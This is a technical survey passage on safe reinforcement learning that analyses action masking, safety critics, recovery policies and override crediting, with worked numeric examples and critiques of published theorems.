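The size of the shift also matters. In an ordinary discounted problem that never ends, adding a constant κ to every reward raises the value of every policy by κ / (1 − γ) and leaves their ranking unchanged. With a gate, the agent receives κ only while it survives. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic, Franz and colleagues, 2026) proves that the shift adds κ times the probability of surviving until a random time set by the discount factor, so κ acts like a fixed Lagrange multiplier on survival.

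For example, suppose a safe route gives a reward of 1 per step forever. A risky route gives 3 per step, but after each step there is a 20% chance of arriving in a state where the gate rejects every action. With γ = 0.9, the safe route is worth 10 and the risky one 3 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.8) = 10.7, so the agent takes the risky route. Adding 1 to every reward changes the values to 20 and 14.3, and the agent takes the safe route. Non-negative rewards therefore ensure that a fully masked state is never worth more than any other state, but they don't ensure that the agent will avoid it.

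The required floor is lower still if danger pays well before the gate closes. Suppose an agent can earn the maximum reward r_max for H steps before it reaches a masked action. To make this worse than any safe alternative, f must satisfy

r_max · (1 − γᴴ) / (1 − γ) + γᴴ · f < r_min / (1 − γ)

which rearranges to

f < ( r_max − (r_max − r_min) / γᴴ ) / (1 − γ)

When H = 0, this reduces to the simple floor. With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.9 and H = 5, f must be below −6.9. If f were zero, the agent could collect a discounted reward of 4.1 on the way to danger and would prefer that to a safe route with no reward.

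*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) uses this kind of argument to set a penalty. It makes unsafe states absorbing, with a reward of −C at every step, so their value is −C / (1 − γ). C has to be large enough to make any path to an unsafe state worse than a safe action.

Tao, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation*, adapt the argument to offline training but mix up two units. They derive the threshold

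ε_rew < r_max − (r_max − r_min) / γᴴ

which is the bound on f without the division by 1 − γ. The division is missing because ε_rew stands for a *reward* that the agent would receive at every step after reaching danger. Their training objective, however, uses ε_rew as an upper limit on the *value* Q_r of unsafe and unfamiliar pairs. With their discount factor of 0.99, the limit should be 100 times as large.

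If all rewards are −1 and γ is 0.9, the derived condition allows any limit below −1. With a limit of −1.1, an unsafe action would still look far better than a safe one worth −10. If rewards are non-negative, the mistake is harmless when comparing a capped action with a safe one, because the limit ε_rew is below r_min and safe values are at least r_min. The limit also applies only to the average over all flagged pairs, so individual pairs can exceed it. The printed loss subtracts the constraint term, which would push the values up. An upper limit requires adding the term, so this is presumably a misprint.

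Other methods do not fix a number in advance. In *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021) leave the reward after termination adjustable. For deterministic problems of fixed length, they prove that a low enough reward gives the same optimal policy as the constrained problem. Their proof also covers budgets, because they add the cost so far to the state and terminate only when it exceeds the limit. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018), an imitation-learning method, learns a reward for the absorbing state from expert demonstrations. Inserting the closed-form value γr / (1 − γ) was much less stable than learning the value by bootstrapping.

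*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) uses a local limit instead of a global floor. When the agent visits a state that looks unlike the demonstrations, the method finds the most similar demonstrated state and penalises any value above the estimate for the demonstrated action there. A local limit suits problems where a good value in one region would be a poor one in another. But the theorem behind it also depends on the signs of the rewards, since it assumes that rewards for unsafe states are at most zero and task rewards are at least zero.

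### States where only some actions are masked

Even with positive rewards, a zeroed target undervalues states that offer a safe choice, if the actor sometimes proposes an unsafe one. Let p be the probability that the actor picks a safe action in the next state, and let V_safe be the average value of the safe actions after rescaling their probabilities. The next value in the target is then

p · V_safe + (1 − p) · f

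Averaging over only the safe next actions gives V_safe, so the gap is (1 − p) · (V_safe − f), or (1 − p) · V_safe when f = 0. Lowering the floor f protects against negative rewards but widens this gap.

The effect compounds over time. If every step gives a reward of 1 and the actor picks a safe action with probability p at each step, the zeroed value is 1 / (1 − γp), the same as if the agent used a discount factor of γp instead of γ. With γ = 0.9, the value is 10 for p = 1, 9.2 for p = 0.99, 5.3 for p = 0.9 and 1.8 for p = 0.5.

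Setting the value of unsafe next actions to zero can change the agent's route. Suppose a narrow corridor has a safe action worth 10 and an unsafe one, and the actor currently picks each half the time. An open area is worth 6 and has no unsafe actions. With the unsafe action counted as zero, the corridor's target value is 5, so the agent learns to go to the open area, even though it would get 10 in the corridor if it always chose the safe action there.

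Training the actor can correct the mistake. In the corridor, the safe action scores 10 and the unsafe one 0, so the actor should learn to pick the safe one, and p should approach 1. This works if the actor can become deterministic and the data include enough of the corridor. If the actor keeps some randomness, training corrects the mistake only partly. Suppose a car's steering angle follows a normal distribution, and only angles within two standard deviations of the mean are safe. The gate then rejects just under 5% of the samples. With γ = 0.99 and a reward of 1 per step, this reduces the value from 100 to about 18.

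Some designers may want a bias that keeps a noisy agent away from the edge of the safe set, but the size of this bias depends on the actor's randomness, the discount factor and the reward scale, not on how bad a violation would be.

### When every sampled action is masked

If the actor proposes only unsafe actions in some state, every term in its objective there is m · Q_r = 0. A small change to the policy leaves these terms at zero, so the gradient is also zero and the actor learns nothing from the states where it most needs to change. It can improve there only if training in other states happens to alter its behaviour, or if it eventually samples a safe action by chance.

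The two usual ways to estimate the gradient behave differently near the edge of the safe set. One samples several actions and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. This method can detect the edge because actions beyond it score zero. The other follows the slope of m · Q_r with respect to the action. The mask is flat on both sides of the edge, so the slope doesn't indicate where the edge is. If actions between 0 and 0.6 are safe and Q_r rises with the action, the gradient pushes the action up to 0.6 and can carry it over the edge, where the slope is zero and the action stops changing.

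Chane-Sane and colleagues describe the same problem for hard termination in walking robots. Once a robot enters the violating region, the episode always terminates, so the robot gets no signal to guide it back. In their simulations, two versions with hard termination collected no reward. Their graded version scales the future value by 1 − δ, where δ increases with the size of the violation, so reducing a violation brings an immediate benefit.

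The drawback is that the limit is no longer strict. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* explains that a small violation leads to only a small chance of termination, so the optimal policy will generally keep violating soft constraints at some rate if doing so earns enough reward.

### Testing CPQ's two theorems

Xu and colleagues' first theorem concerns the cost critic. It gives a weight α that should raise the cost estimate of every unfamiliar action to at least l. An action counts as unfamiliar if its probability in the dataset, π_β, is at most ε times its probability under ν. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

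Q̂_c = Q_c + (α / 2) · (I − γP)⁻¹ · (ν / π_β)

where I is the identity matrix and P contains the transition probabilities between state-action pairs under the actor. This formula is correct. To find α, Xu and colleagues then multiply an inequality by I − γP, stating that all its entries are non-negative. They are not. Each off-diagonal entry is −γ times a probability, so it is negative whenever the transition is possible. The matrix with non-negative entries is the *inverse*, which equals I + γP + γ²P² + …. Multiplying an inequality by a matrix with negative entries can make it false.

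Consider a two-state example in which all costs are zero, l is 10 and γ is 0.9. In the first state, the dataset contains a certain action 1% of the time while ν always picks it, so ε = 0.01 and ν / π_β = 100. That action leads to a second state, whose only action returns to the same state and has a ratio of 1. If the theorem's bound is read as a matrix product, it gives α = 2 × 0.01 × (10 − 0.9 × 10) = 0.02. The estimate in the second state is then 0.01 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.1, and the estimate for the rare action in the first state is 0.01 × 100 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 1.09, when it should be at least 10.

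The theorem is easy to repair by choosing α to be at least 2ε times the largest shortfall l − Q_c. This is enough because the inverse is at least as large as I in every entry, so the formula raises the estimate for each unfamiliar action by at least α / (2ε). In the example, this gives α = 0.2 and an estimate of 10.9. Tao and colleagues repeat the original error in their proof, and a similar repair should work there.

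Two limitations remain after the repair. First, the theorem requires ν to choose only actions that occur in the dataset, so it covers rare actions but not absent ones, which are the main problem in offline learning. Second, Xu and colleagues intend to leave the costs of familiar actions unchanged, but the formula also raises the cost of any action that can lead to an unfamiliar one. If the actor picks an unfamiliar action half the time in the next state, and training has raised that action's cost by 15, the cost of the familiar action before it rises by 0.9 × 0.5 × 15 = 6.75, which may be enough for the gate to reject it.

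The first part of the second theorem is that the estimated cost V̂_c is at most l in every recorded state once training has converged. Xu and colleagues say this follows easily from the actor's objective, and it does if the actor chooses only actions that pass the gate. But if every action in a state fails the gate, the objective is zero whatever the actor does, and V̂_c is above l. A dataset with unsafe episodes is likely to contain such states.

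Even where the claim holds, it concerns the estimated cost, not the true cost. This is enough with exact updates in a table, because the formula above shows that the estimates are never too low. But a neural network trained on limited data will underestimate the cost of some actions, and the gate will let those actions through. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that the deployed policy stays within its budget.

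The second part limits the difference between the estimated reward value and the value of the best safe policy:

| V*_r − V̂_r | ≤ 4γ / (1 − γ)³ · G(ε) · √δ

G(ε) depends on how well the dataset covers the relevant states, and δ bounds the critics' errors in following their updates. If the updates are exact, δ is zero and the two values should be equal. But with a reward of 1 per step and an actor that proposes masked actions 10% of the time, exact updates give a value of 5.3, while the best safe policy is worth 10. The proof sketch includes a term for the actor's shortfall, but the assumption about δ does not bound it.

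Liu and colleagues prove a more careful bound for their version of the zeroed update, with separate terms for the amount of data, the limits of the critic and the actor, and errors in estimating how common each pair is. The bound compares the learned policy only with policies that rarely leave the well-covered pairs. If such a policy spends a discounted fraction ε_ζ of its time outside them, the bound allows an extra loss of V_max · ε_ζ / (1 − γ), where V_max is the largest possible value. With V_max = 10, γ = 0.9 and ε_ζ = 0.01, that loss is 1.

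## Leaving unsafe or overridden steps out of the training loss

With a zeroed target, the agent still trains on every recorded step. A designer can instead drop unsafe steps from the training loss, so that the agent learns only from safe experience. This can make the agent reckless if the mask depends on what happened after a step instead of on the step's state and action.

### Selecting by action or by outcome

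Take a table of estimates and a single state-action pair. Each recorded step from that pair supplies a TD target y, which varies because the reward and the next state vary. With a mask w on the loss, the estimate moves towards the average target among the steps that the mask keeps:

Q(s, a) → E( w · y | s, a ) / E( w | s, a )

If w depends only on s and a, it is the same for every step from this pair. The formula then gives the ordinary average when w is 1, and the learner never updates the pair's initial estimate when w is 0. But if w depends on the outcome, the mask keeps some steps from the pair and drops others, so the average covers only the outcomes of the steps it keeps.

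For example, suppose an action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 and otherwise causes a crash, with a reward of −20 and a cost of 1. Its true value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−20) = −1.1, and its true expected cost is 0.1. A safe alternative has a value of 0.5.

| Steps in the loss | Value of risky action | Cost of risky action | Preferred action |
|---|---|---|---|
| All steps | −1.1 | 0.1 | safe |
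| All except crashes | 1 | 0 | risky |
| None from the risky action | initial value | initial value | depends on the initial value |

The error in the second row is the crash probability times the gap between the good and bad outcomes, 0.1 × 21 = 2.1. More data will not reduce it. A crash that happened once in a thousand attempts, with a reward of −2,099, would produce the same error.

Bootstrapping increases the error. Suppose the agent can repeat the risky action until it crashes, and γ is 0.9. The true value of doing so is −1.1 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.9) = −5.8, but a learner that drops crashes estimates it as 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. Repeating the safe action forever is worth 5, so the learner wrongly prefers the risky action.

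*Replay For Safety* contains a general version of this result. If an algorithm chooses which steps to replay by their outcome, and the replay probabilities converge, Q-learning converges to the solution of a different decision process, with altered rewards and transition probabilities. If the algorithm drops crashes, they never happen in that process. *Replay For Safety* uses this effect to make the learned policy more cautious, by replaying the worst outcomes of actions whose rewards vary a lot.

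The two kinds of mask coincide when the state and action fully determine the outcome. When the mask uses information that the critic lacks, they can differ without the designer noticing. Suppose a planner has a sensor for ice and rejects fast driving on icy roads, but the critic receives only the car's speed and position. The critic's inputs are the same on dry and icy roads, and the mask keeps only the dry-road outcomes of fast driving, so the critic learns the dry-road value for both roads.

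### Why the cost critic must see unsafe steps

The reward critic's error is less serious if the cost critic is correct. If crashes are missing only from the reward critic's data, a penalty method scores the risky action at 1 − 0.1λ, which falls below 0.5 once λ exceeds 5. If they are missing from both critics' data, the estimated cost is zero and the score is 1 for every λ, so no penalty can change the agent's choice. A gate that compares the estimated cost with a limit also fails, because zero is within any limit. Unsafe steps therefore have to stay in the cost critic's loss, even if the designer removes them from the reward critic's.

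Even without a mask, a cost critic can have too few unsafe steps to learn from because the agent improves. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) trains a safety critic to predict whether a four-legged robot will get through the next H steps without a failure that ends the episode. As failures become rare, a single replay buffer fills with safe steps, and the critic can forget failures it once recognised. The method therefore keeps safe and unsafe steps in separate buffers and draws a fixed share of every training batch from each.

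This again selects data by outcome, but now errs toward caution. If 1% of recorded steps are unsafe but half of each batch comes from the unsafe buffer, the sampling multiplies the odds of failure by 99. A true failure probability of 0.1 has odds of 1 to 9, which become 11 to 1, so the critic learns a probability of 0.92. Ju and colleagues expect the two buffers to help keep the predictions calibrated and reduce missed failures. A reduction in missed failures is plausible, but a fixed ratio on its own makes the predicted probabilities too high. Subtracting ln 99 ≈ 4.6 from the critic's output before converting it to a probability would correct the prediction in this example.

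Another way to supply failures is to collect them in advance. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) trains its safety critic on recorded constraint violations before the agent starts its task. The recordings only need to show how violations can happen, not how to complete the task. A person can supervise their collection, so the agent doesn't have to cause every failure itself to learn about it.

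### What fills the gaps

In tabular learning, a state-action pair that is dropped from training keeps its initial value, which the designer chooses. Zero is a poor choice when safe actions have negative values, because the dropped action then has a higher value than the safe ones. Setting targets to zero causes the same problem.

A neural network instead estimates the missing values by extrapolating from the state-action pairs it did learn. Suppose driving at 10, 20 and 30 km/h is worth 1, 2 and 3, while driving at 50 km/h is worth −20 because the car leaves the road. If the mask drops every step at 50 km/h, a critic that fits a straight line will estimate the value there as 5. A maximum over all actions would then select 50 km/h, as happens with out-of-distribution actions in offline training. Real networks extrapolate less predictably, but the loss doesn't correct their errors on dropped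 steps either. Dropping unsafe steps is therefore safe only if the target and the policy also exclude those actions.

Safety critics have this problem too. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies a robot arm that must pick up an open bag without spilling its contents. The safety critic evaluates a separate task policy's proposed actions. If the critic learns only from a policy trained to avoid spills, it may never see a grasp and so has little basis for evaluating one. Nakamura and colleagues mix actions from both policies into the training data, using a learned simulator so that mistakes do no damage. On the real robot, the rate of safe task completion rose from 38% with an earlier switching filter to 80%. Their method also gives the critic a smoother measure of danger, so the improvement isn't due to the data mix alone.

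Another solution is to teach the network directly that certain actions are bad. *I'm Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Seurin, Preux and Pietquin, 2019) considers systems that refuse forbidden actions. A refusal leaves the state unchanged and gives no reward, so the Q-learning target for the refused action is γ · max Q(s, a′) in the same state. If the best action has a value of 1 and γ is 0.99, the refused action has a value of 0.99. This value is correct, but approximation errors can easily hide the 0.01 gap, and the agent keeps trying forbidden actions.

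Seurin and colleagues add a margin loss for each refused action a⁻:

( Q(s, a⁻) + m − min over valid actions a of Q(s, a) )², when the expression in brackets is positive

Setting m = 0.1 pushes the refused action's value at least 0.1 below that of every valid action. A second network learns from the system's past responses to predict which actions are valid. For each recorded state, its loss includes only the action the agent tried. This mask is harmless because it depends on which action was tried and keeps both refusals and acceptances.

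In a maze with 15 actions, of which only three worked in any given room, ordinary deep Q-learning found the exit about 20% of the time. In a text-based game with 46 actions, it succeeded about half the time. With the margin loss, the agent took fewer forbidden actions and succeeded more often in both. But Seurin and colleagues compared it only with ordinary deep Q-learning, so a simple penalty for each refusal might have worked just as well.

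The margin also distorts the values. A refused action wastes one step, while a valid step away from the goal wastes two, so the refused action should rank higher (0.99 against 0.98). The margin reverses this order, which does no harm when the best valid action still ranks first. But if every ordinary step has a reward of −1 and a refusal has a reward of 0, the agent can maximise its reward by proposing forbidden actions forever. The Q-learning loss then pushes the values of forbidden actions above those of valid ones, while the margin loss pushes them below.

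### Which action gets the credit

When a safeguard replaces an action instead of refusing it, the designer can credit the outcome to the proposed action or the executed one, or drop the step from the training loss. In the warehouse example, the robot's value estimates are 10 for the loading bay and 6 for the way round. The robot proposes the loading bay, the safeguard sends it round, and the outcome is worth 6.

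| Credited action | Estimate for loading bay | Estimate for way round |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | moves towards 6 | stays at 6 |
| Executed | stays at 10 | stays at 6 |
| Neither | stays at 10 | stays at 6 |

The robot will keep proposing an unsafe action unless training attributes the outcome of the override to that proposal. Thananjeyan and colleagues therefore relabel overridden steps. In their system, a recovery policy takes over whenever the safety critic's estimated risk for the proposed action exceeds a threshold. The task policy then trains on the proposed action, paired with the reward and next state that resulted from the recovery policy's action. The safety critic trains on the executed action because it has to predict what that action does.

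Relabelling has two weaknesses. First, it gives the loading bay and the way round the same value, 6, so the robot has no reason to stop proposing the loading bay and still depends on the safeguard. Second, relabelled records go out of date, unlike records of the executed action, because Recovery RL keeps updating its safety critic and recovery policy. An old record may contain an override that the current system would not make.

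### Action aliasing

The tie at 6 is a simple case of action aliasing, which *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) describes in filters that replace an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. If a car may steer by at most 1 degree, proposals of 1.5, 2 and 5 degrees all become 1 degree and have identical outcomes.

A critic trained on proposed actions is therefore flat above 1 degree. An actor that proposes 2 degrees and follows the critic's slope gets no signal, even if 0.5 degrees would be much better. Training the critic on executed actions doesn't fix this. The critic then has a useful slope at 1 degree, but the actor's update multiplies it by the filter's slope (how much the executed action changes when the proposal changes), which is zero above 1 degree. With several action dimensions, the actor can still learn to move along the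 edge of the safe set, but not straight back towards the set.

Markgraf and colleagues prove that the two designs have the same optimal values, and that their updates are identical for a common family of algorithms with stochastic policies and critics that estimate state values rather than action values. With deterministic actors, the designs behave differently because a learned critic is never perfectly flat and so lets some signal through, whereas the filter's slope is exactly zero in the blocked direction.

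Their experiments with TD3, an algorithm with a deterministic actor, fit this explanation. Crediting the proposed action gave clearly higher returns in quadrotor control, obstacle navigation and building energy management. The two designs performed about equally on a pendulum. Several runs that credited the executed action failed to converge.

The usual remedy is a penalty proportional to the squared distance between the proposed and executed actions, which gives the actor a gradient towards the safe set. Markgraf and colleagues note that a penalty on the current action alone moves the actor only to the edge of the set, where the penalty is zero. If the penalty is included in the reward or has its own critic, the actor also learns to avoid future interventions and can move into the interior. With these additions, crediting the executed action did at least as well as crediting the proposed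 one in all four tasks, but took 3 to 12 times as long to compute. The comparison used the best of four penalty weights for each method, and on the pendulum a large weight made the proposal-based version much worse.

### The masked policy gradient in SafeExplorer

Dropping overridden steps can be exactly right for policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly, making an action more likely when its return is better than expected. *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) shows this for proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used on-policy method, and tests it on simulated walking robots. The main policy acts while the robot's height and tilt are close to those of a normal upright pose. Outside this safe region, a fixed recovery policy takes over until the robot returns or falls. The safe region grows during training.

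The probability of a trajectory is a product of three kinds of factor: the main policy's action probabilities, the recovery policy's, and the environment's transition probabilities. Only the first kind depends on the main policy's parameters θ, so only those factors remain in the gradient:

∇J_mix(θ) = E( R · Σ over steps t in the safe region of ∇ log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) )

R is the return of the whole trajectory, including the recovery steps. The mask removes the recovery policy's actions from the sum but keeps their consequences, so a fall during recovery still counts against the actions that led to it. This avoids the selection by outcome that made the crashing action look good. The formula doesn't use the recovery policy's action probabilities, so it also works for a deterministic recovery policy, where methods that reweight steps by a ratio of probabilities fail.

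The estimate is unbiased for J_mix, the expected return with the recovery policy standing by. It is not generally unbiased for J, the return of the main policy on its own. Daneshmand and colleagues bound the difference by

| J − J_mix | ≤ 2 · r_max · β / (1 − γ)²

where r_max is the largest absolute reward and β is the discounted share of time that the main policy alone would spend outside the safe region. With γ = 0.99, the bound says something useful only if β is below 1%. In practice, the trained policy for Ant, a four-legged robot, still earned 3,124 with the recovery policy switched off. The policy for Go1, a model of a commercial robot dog, earned less without the recovery policy, which was still active on about 5% of steps at the end of training.

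#### When masking is the right choice

Suppose the recovery policy always takes action B in some state, the main policy would choose B with probability p, and the return is 5. Crediting the executed action adds 5 / p (5 times the derivative of ln p) to the gradient with respect to p. For p = 0.01 this is 500, although the main policy had no influence on the result. Crediting the action the main policy proposed adds 5 / p with probability p and −5 / (1 − p) otherwise, which averages to zero, while masking the step always adds zero.

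Daneshmand and colleagues say that Recovery RL's relabelling biases on-policy updates. But the calculation shows that relabelling adds noise and no bias when the takeover depends only on the state.

Daneshmand and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't apply if the takeover depends on the proposed action, because changing θ then also changes how often the safeguard intervenes. Projection filters and Recovery RL's own trigger both depend on the proposed action. Suppose an allowed action has a return of 0 and an overridden one, proposed with probability p, has a return of −4. The expected return is −4p, so the correct gradient with respect to p is −4. The masked gradient uses only the allowed action and is 0 × (−1 / (1 − p)) = 0, so the agent never learns to avoid the override. Crediting the return to the proposed action gives the correct gradient, p × (−4) × (1 / p) = −4.

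#### Normalisation and the critic

The practical algorithm divides the masked sum by the number of safe steps in the batch, which is itself random. For a batch of B independent steps, of which a share α is recovery, Daneshmand and colleagues derive a relative bias of approximately

(1 / B) · ( α / (1 − α) − ρ · CV(g) · CV(D) )

Here D is 1 on safe steps and 0 on recovery steps, g is one component of a step's masked gradient, CV is the standard deviation divided by the mean, and ρ is the correlation between g and D. They estimate a relative bias between 0.0001 and 0.001 from the first term, but the second term always cancels the first. Because g is zero whenever D is zero, the covariance of g and D is α times the mean of g, so the second term also equals α / (1 − α). If steps are independent and the batch contains at least one safe step, the average over safe steps is exactly unbiased up to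 a constant factor.

Any real bias comes from steps that are not independent. Suppose two ten-step episodes are equally likely, one with ten safe steps that each have a gradient of 1, and the other with two safe steps that each have a gradient of 4. The average over all safe steps is 18 / 12 = 1.5. If each batch contains a single episode, the expected result is (1 + 4) / 2 = 2.5, because the episode with more recovery steps gets too much weight. Dividing the summed gradient by the full batch size would avoid this, but updates would be smaller when the recovery policy acts often.

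PPO also trains a critic that estimates the value of each state. Daneshmand and colleagues recommend masking the critic's loss on recovery states too if it would have to learn their values by bootstrapping, since its targets would then depend on its own estimates. But all bootstrapping is circular in this way. Masking also means that the critic has to extrapolate the value of the first recovery state, which is still used in the target for the last step before a takeover.

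SafeExplorer avoids the difficulty by calculating the values of recovery states. Training assigns no reward during recovery, so if the robot returns to the safe region after k steps, the value at the takeover is γᵏ times the critic's estimate for the state it returns to. If the robot falls after k steps, the value is γᵏ⁻¹ times the reward on the final step. If the robot and the recovery policy are deterministic, the calculation is exact apart from the critic's error on return. The critic can then train on every step. For Ant, recovery took 159 steps on average, and 0.99¹⁵⁹ is 0.20, so a typical takeover removes most of the future value.

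#### What the ablations show

The last component is an imitation loss, which makes the main policy more likely to choose the recovery policy's actions. A hard gate limits this loss to recoveries that succeeded. Selecting by outcome avoids the mistake in the crash example here because the recovery policy is deterministic, so the gate changes which states count but not which action the main policy copies in each state. A soft gate instead weights each action by the change in estimated value over the recovery. A negative weight pushes the main policy away from the recovery action.

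The table gives the average reward near the end of training and the total number of falls during training. HalfCheetah is a two-legged runner that moves in a vertical plane. The first and last rows are averages over ten runs, and the others are averages over five.

| Variant | HalfCheetah: reward / falls | Ant: reward / falls | Go1: reward / falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | 4,884 / 165 | 1,364 / 4,505 | 6,004 / 2,844 |
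| Mask, learned recovery values | 1,982 / 306 | 222 / 50,011 | 4,374 / 972 |
| Mask, calculated recovery values | 3,870 / 73 | 174 / 35,481 | 4,473 / 926 |
| The same with soft-gated imitation | 2,645 / 1,215 | 663 / 11,745 | 4,142 / 2,044 |
| The same with hard-gated imitation (SafeExplorer) | 3,855 / 15 | 2,698 / 866 | 5,509 / 830 |

Adding the mask alone lowered the reward on all three robots and increased falls on two. The extrapolated values at recovery states may be part of the reason. The first row is also a poor baseline for testing the mask, because PPO almost ignores recovery steps in that variant even without one. For those steps, the PPO ratio divides the current probability of the recovery action by the stored probability of the action that the main policy proposed. Recovery actions are very unlikely under the main policy, so the ratio is close to zero.

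Daneshmand and colleagues ran a cleaner test by deleting the mask from two variants that store the recovery action's own probability. Average rewards on HalfCheetah and Go1 dropped to between −552 and 193, and the Go1 variants fell over more than 100,000 times. The policy loss reached about 10⁷, compared with about 10⁻³ with the mask. The 5 / p term predicts this instability. Masking is clearly necessary when the alternative is treating recovery actions as the main policy's own.

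Most of SafeExplorer's advantage over the other masked variants comes from the hard-gated imitation. In ten runs, a variant that kept the mask and this imitation loss but learned its recovery values scored 4,278, 2,866 and 5,049 on the three robots, with 72, 662 and 626 falls, which is close to the full method's results. The benefit of calculating the recovery values instead is less certain, since a ten-run repeat of the third row scored only 2,608 on HalfCheetah.

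Compared with PPO without a recovery policy, SafeExplorer reduced training falls by factors of 255 on HalfCheetah, 43 on Ant and 21 on Go1. But the robots also fell while the recovery policies were being trained, and counting those falls against a single training run lowers the factors to 21, 2.0 and 2.8. The large reductions on Ant and Go1 therefore depend on reusing the recovery policy or training it where falls do little harm.

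## Learning the mask and what its errors do

If the designer has neither a list of forbidden actions nor a reliable model of the system, the agent has to learn the mask too. Usually, this means training a safety critic and accepting an action if the critic's estimate is at or below a threshold. The threshold can represent a budget, a probability or a worst case, depending on what the critic estimates.

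### Three safety critics

The simplest choice is the cost critic, which satisfies

Q_c(s, a) = c(s, a) + γ · E( Q_c(s′, a′) ), with a′ drawn from the policy

CPQ's test, Q_c ≤ l, treats the threshold l as a budget. It works badly for a state-wise constraint, where the limit is zero. Costs are never negative, so a safe action has a true value of zero, and any positive error in the estimate makes the test reject it. When Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024) compared the cost critic with an alternative in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model*, they had to raise its limit from zero to 0.001.

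Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, estimate the probability of failure instead. Their method, SQRL, treats a failure such as a fall as the end of the episode. With f(s) equal to 1 in a failure state and 0 elsewhere, the critic satisfies

Q_f(s, a) = f(s) + (1 − f(s)) · γ · E( Q_f(s′, a′) )

With γ = 1, this would be the probability of ever failing. A smaller γ discounts distant failures, so with γ = 0.9, a failure that is certain to happen 20 steps away counts as 0.12 and is allowed under a threshold of 0.2. In a navigation task with a narrow bridge between two lava pits, the agent took the long way round with a threshold of 0.05 and crossed the bridge with a threshold of 0.2.

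A reachability critic, like the hazard critic of Keswani and colleagues, records the worst future violation. It needs a function h(s) that is positive when a state violates the constraint and negative when there is room to spare, such as a robot's required distance from a wall minus its actual distance. In a deterministic system, the worst value of h under the safest continuation satisfies

Q_h(s, a) = max( h(s), min over a′ of Q_h(s′, a′) )

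If Q_h is zero or less, some continuation never violates the constraint. Zheng and colleagues prefer this test for hard constraints because Q_h can be positive or negative. An action well within the constraint has a clearly negative value, so a small error in the estimate doesn't change the result.

The equation has too many solutions, however, since any constant above the largest h satisfies it. FISOR, the method of Zheng and colleagues, therefore uses a discounted version, which is a contraction and has only one solution:

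Q_h(s, a) = (1 − γ) · h(s) + γ · max( h(s), min over a′ of Q_h(s′, a′) )

Discounting can hide a violation that is still some steps away. Suppose a drone flies 5 metres above its minimum height until its battery dies, and then lies 1 metre below it. The true worst case is 1 throughout. With γ = 0.9, the value one step before the fall is 0.1 × (−5) + 0.9 × 1 = 0.4. Two steps before, it is 0.1 × (−5) + 0.9 × 0.4 = −0.14, so the gate accepts a flight that is certain to fail. With γ = 0.99, the sign is wrong 19 or more steps before the fall. *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses the same discounted target and describes the sign of its critic as a practical estimate, not a formal certificate.

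Offline, the minimum over next actions can pick unfamiliar actions whose danger the network underestimates. FISOR avoids this by fitting a state value V_h to the recorded actions only, with an asymmetric loss:

| τ − 1(u > 0) | · u², where u = Q_h(s, a) − V_h(s)

With τ = 0.9, actions more dangerous than V_h get a weight of 0.1 and safer ones a weight of 0.9, which moves V_h towards the value of the safest recorded action. If a state has two equally common actions with values −1 and 3, their average is 1, so the state looks infeasible. The asymmetric fit gives 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 3 = −0.6, which correctly marks the state as feasible. With τ = 0.7, the fit is 0.2, which marks the state as infeasible, a false-unsafe error.

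FISOR then trains a policy to imitate the recorded actions, weighting some more than others. In feasible states it gives more weight to actions that pass the gate and have high reward values, and in infeasible states to actions with a smaller worst violation. The reward values are trained separately, without the gate, so they can include reward that comes after an unsafe action, as in the fork example.

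### Small errors and large jumps

A gate can turn a small error in the cost critic into a large error in the reward critic. In the warehouse example, the loading bay has a reward value of 10 and an expected future cost of 2, while the way round has a reward value of 6 and no cost. Suppose the limit is 1.95 and the cost critic underestimates the loading bay's cost by e.

| Error e | Estimated cost | Loading bay | TD target for rolling forward |
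|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | rejected | 6.4 |
| 0.04 | 1.96 | rejected | 6.4 |
| 0.05 | 1.95 | accepted | 10 |
| 0.50 | 1.50 | accepted | 10 |

Even a tiny error, if it changes the gate's decision, makes the target jump by γ times the difference between the two reward values, 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. The contraction property doesn't prevent this, because it limits the effect of errors in Q_r only while the gate stays fixed. If every state's maximum could change by 4, the values could change by up to 0.9 × 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 36.

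The maximum also tends to select actions that the gate wrongly marks as safe. Suppose a gate lets each unsafe action through with probability 0.02, independently of the others. With 20 unsafe actions, the chance that at least one passes is 33%, and with 100 it is 87%. If the unsafe actions have the highest reward estimates, the maximum selects one of them whenever any pass. Online, the agent will then take that action, and the resulting cost corrects the estimate if the cost critic trains on unsafe steps. Offline, the error persists because the agent collects no new data.

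False-unsafe errors can last even longer. Suppose an action has an average cost of 0.5, the limit is 1, and an unlucky sample has raised the estimate to 1.2. The gate rejects the action, so the agent never tries it again and collects no data that could lower the estimate. The reward target also excludes the action's value, which can make the route to that state look worse than it is.

During pre-training, SQRL samples actions with an estimated risk just below the threshold, to learn more about the boundary. This works well for finding false-safe errors but less well for false-unsafe ones, because actions just above the threshold remain untried and the network can correct their risk estimates only by generalising from nearby actions.

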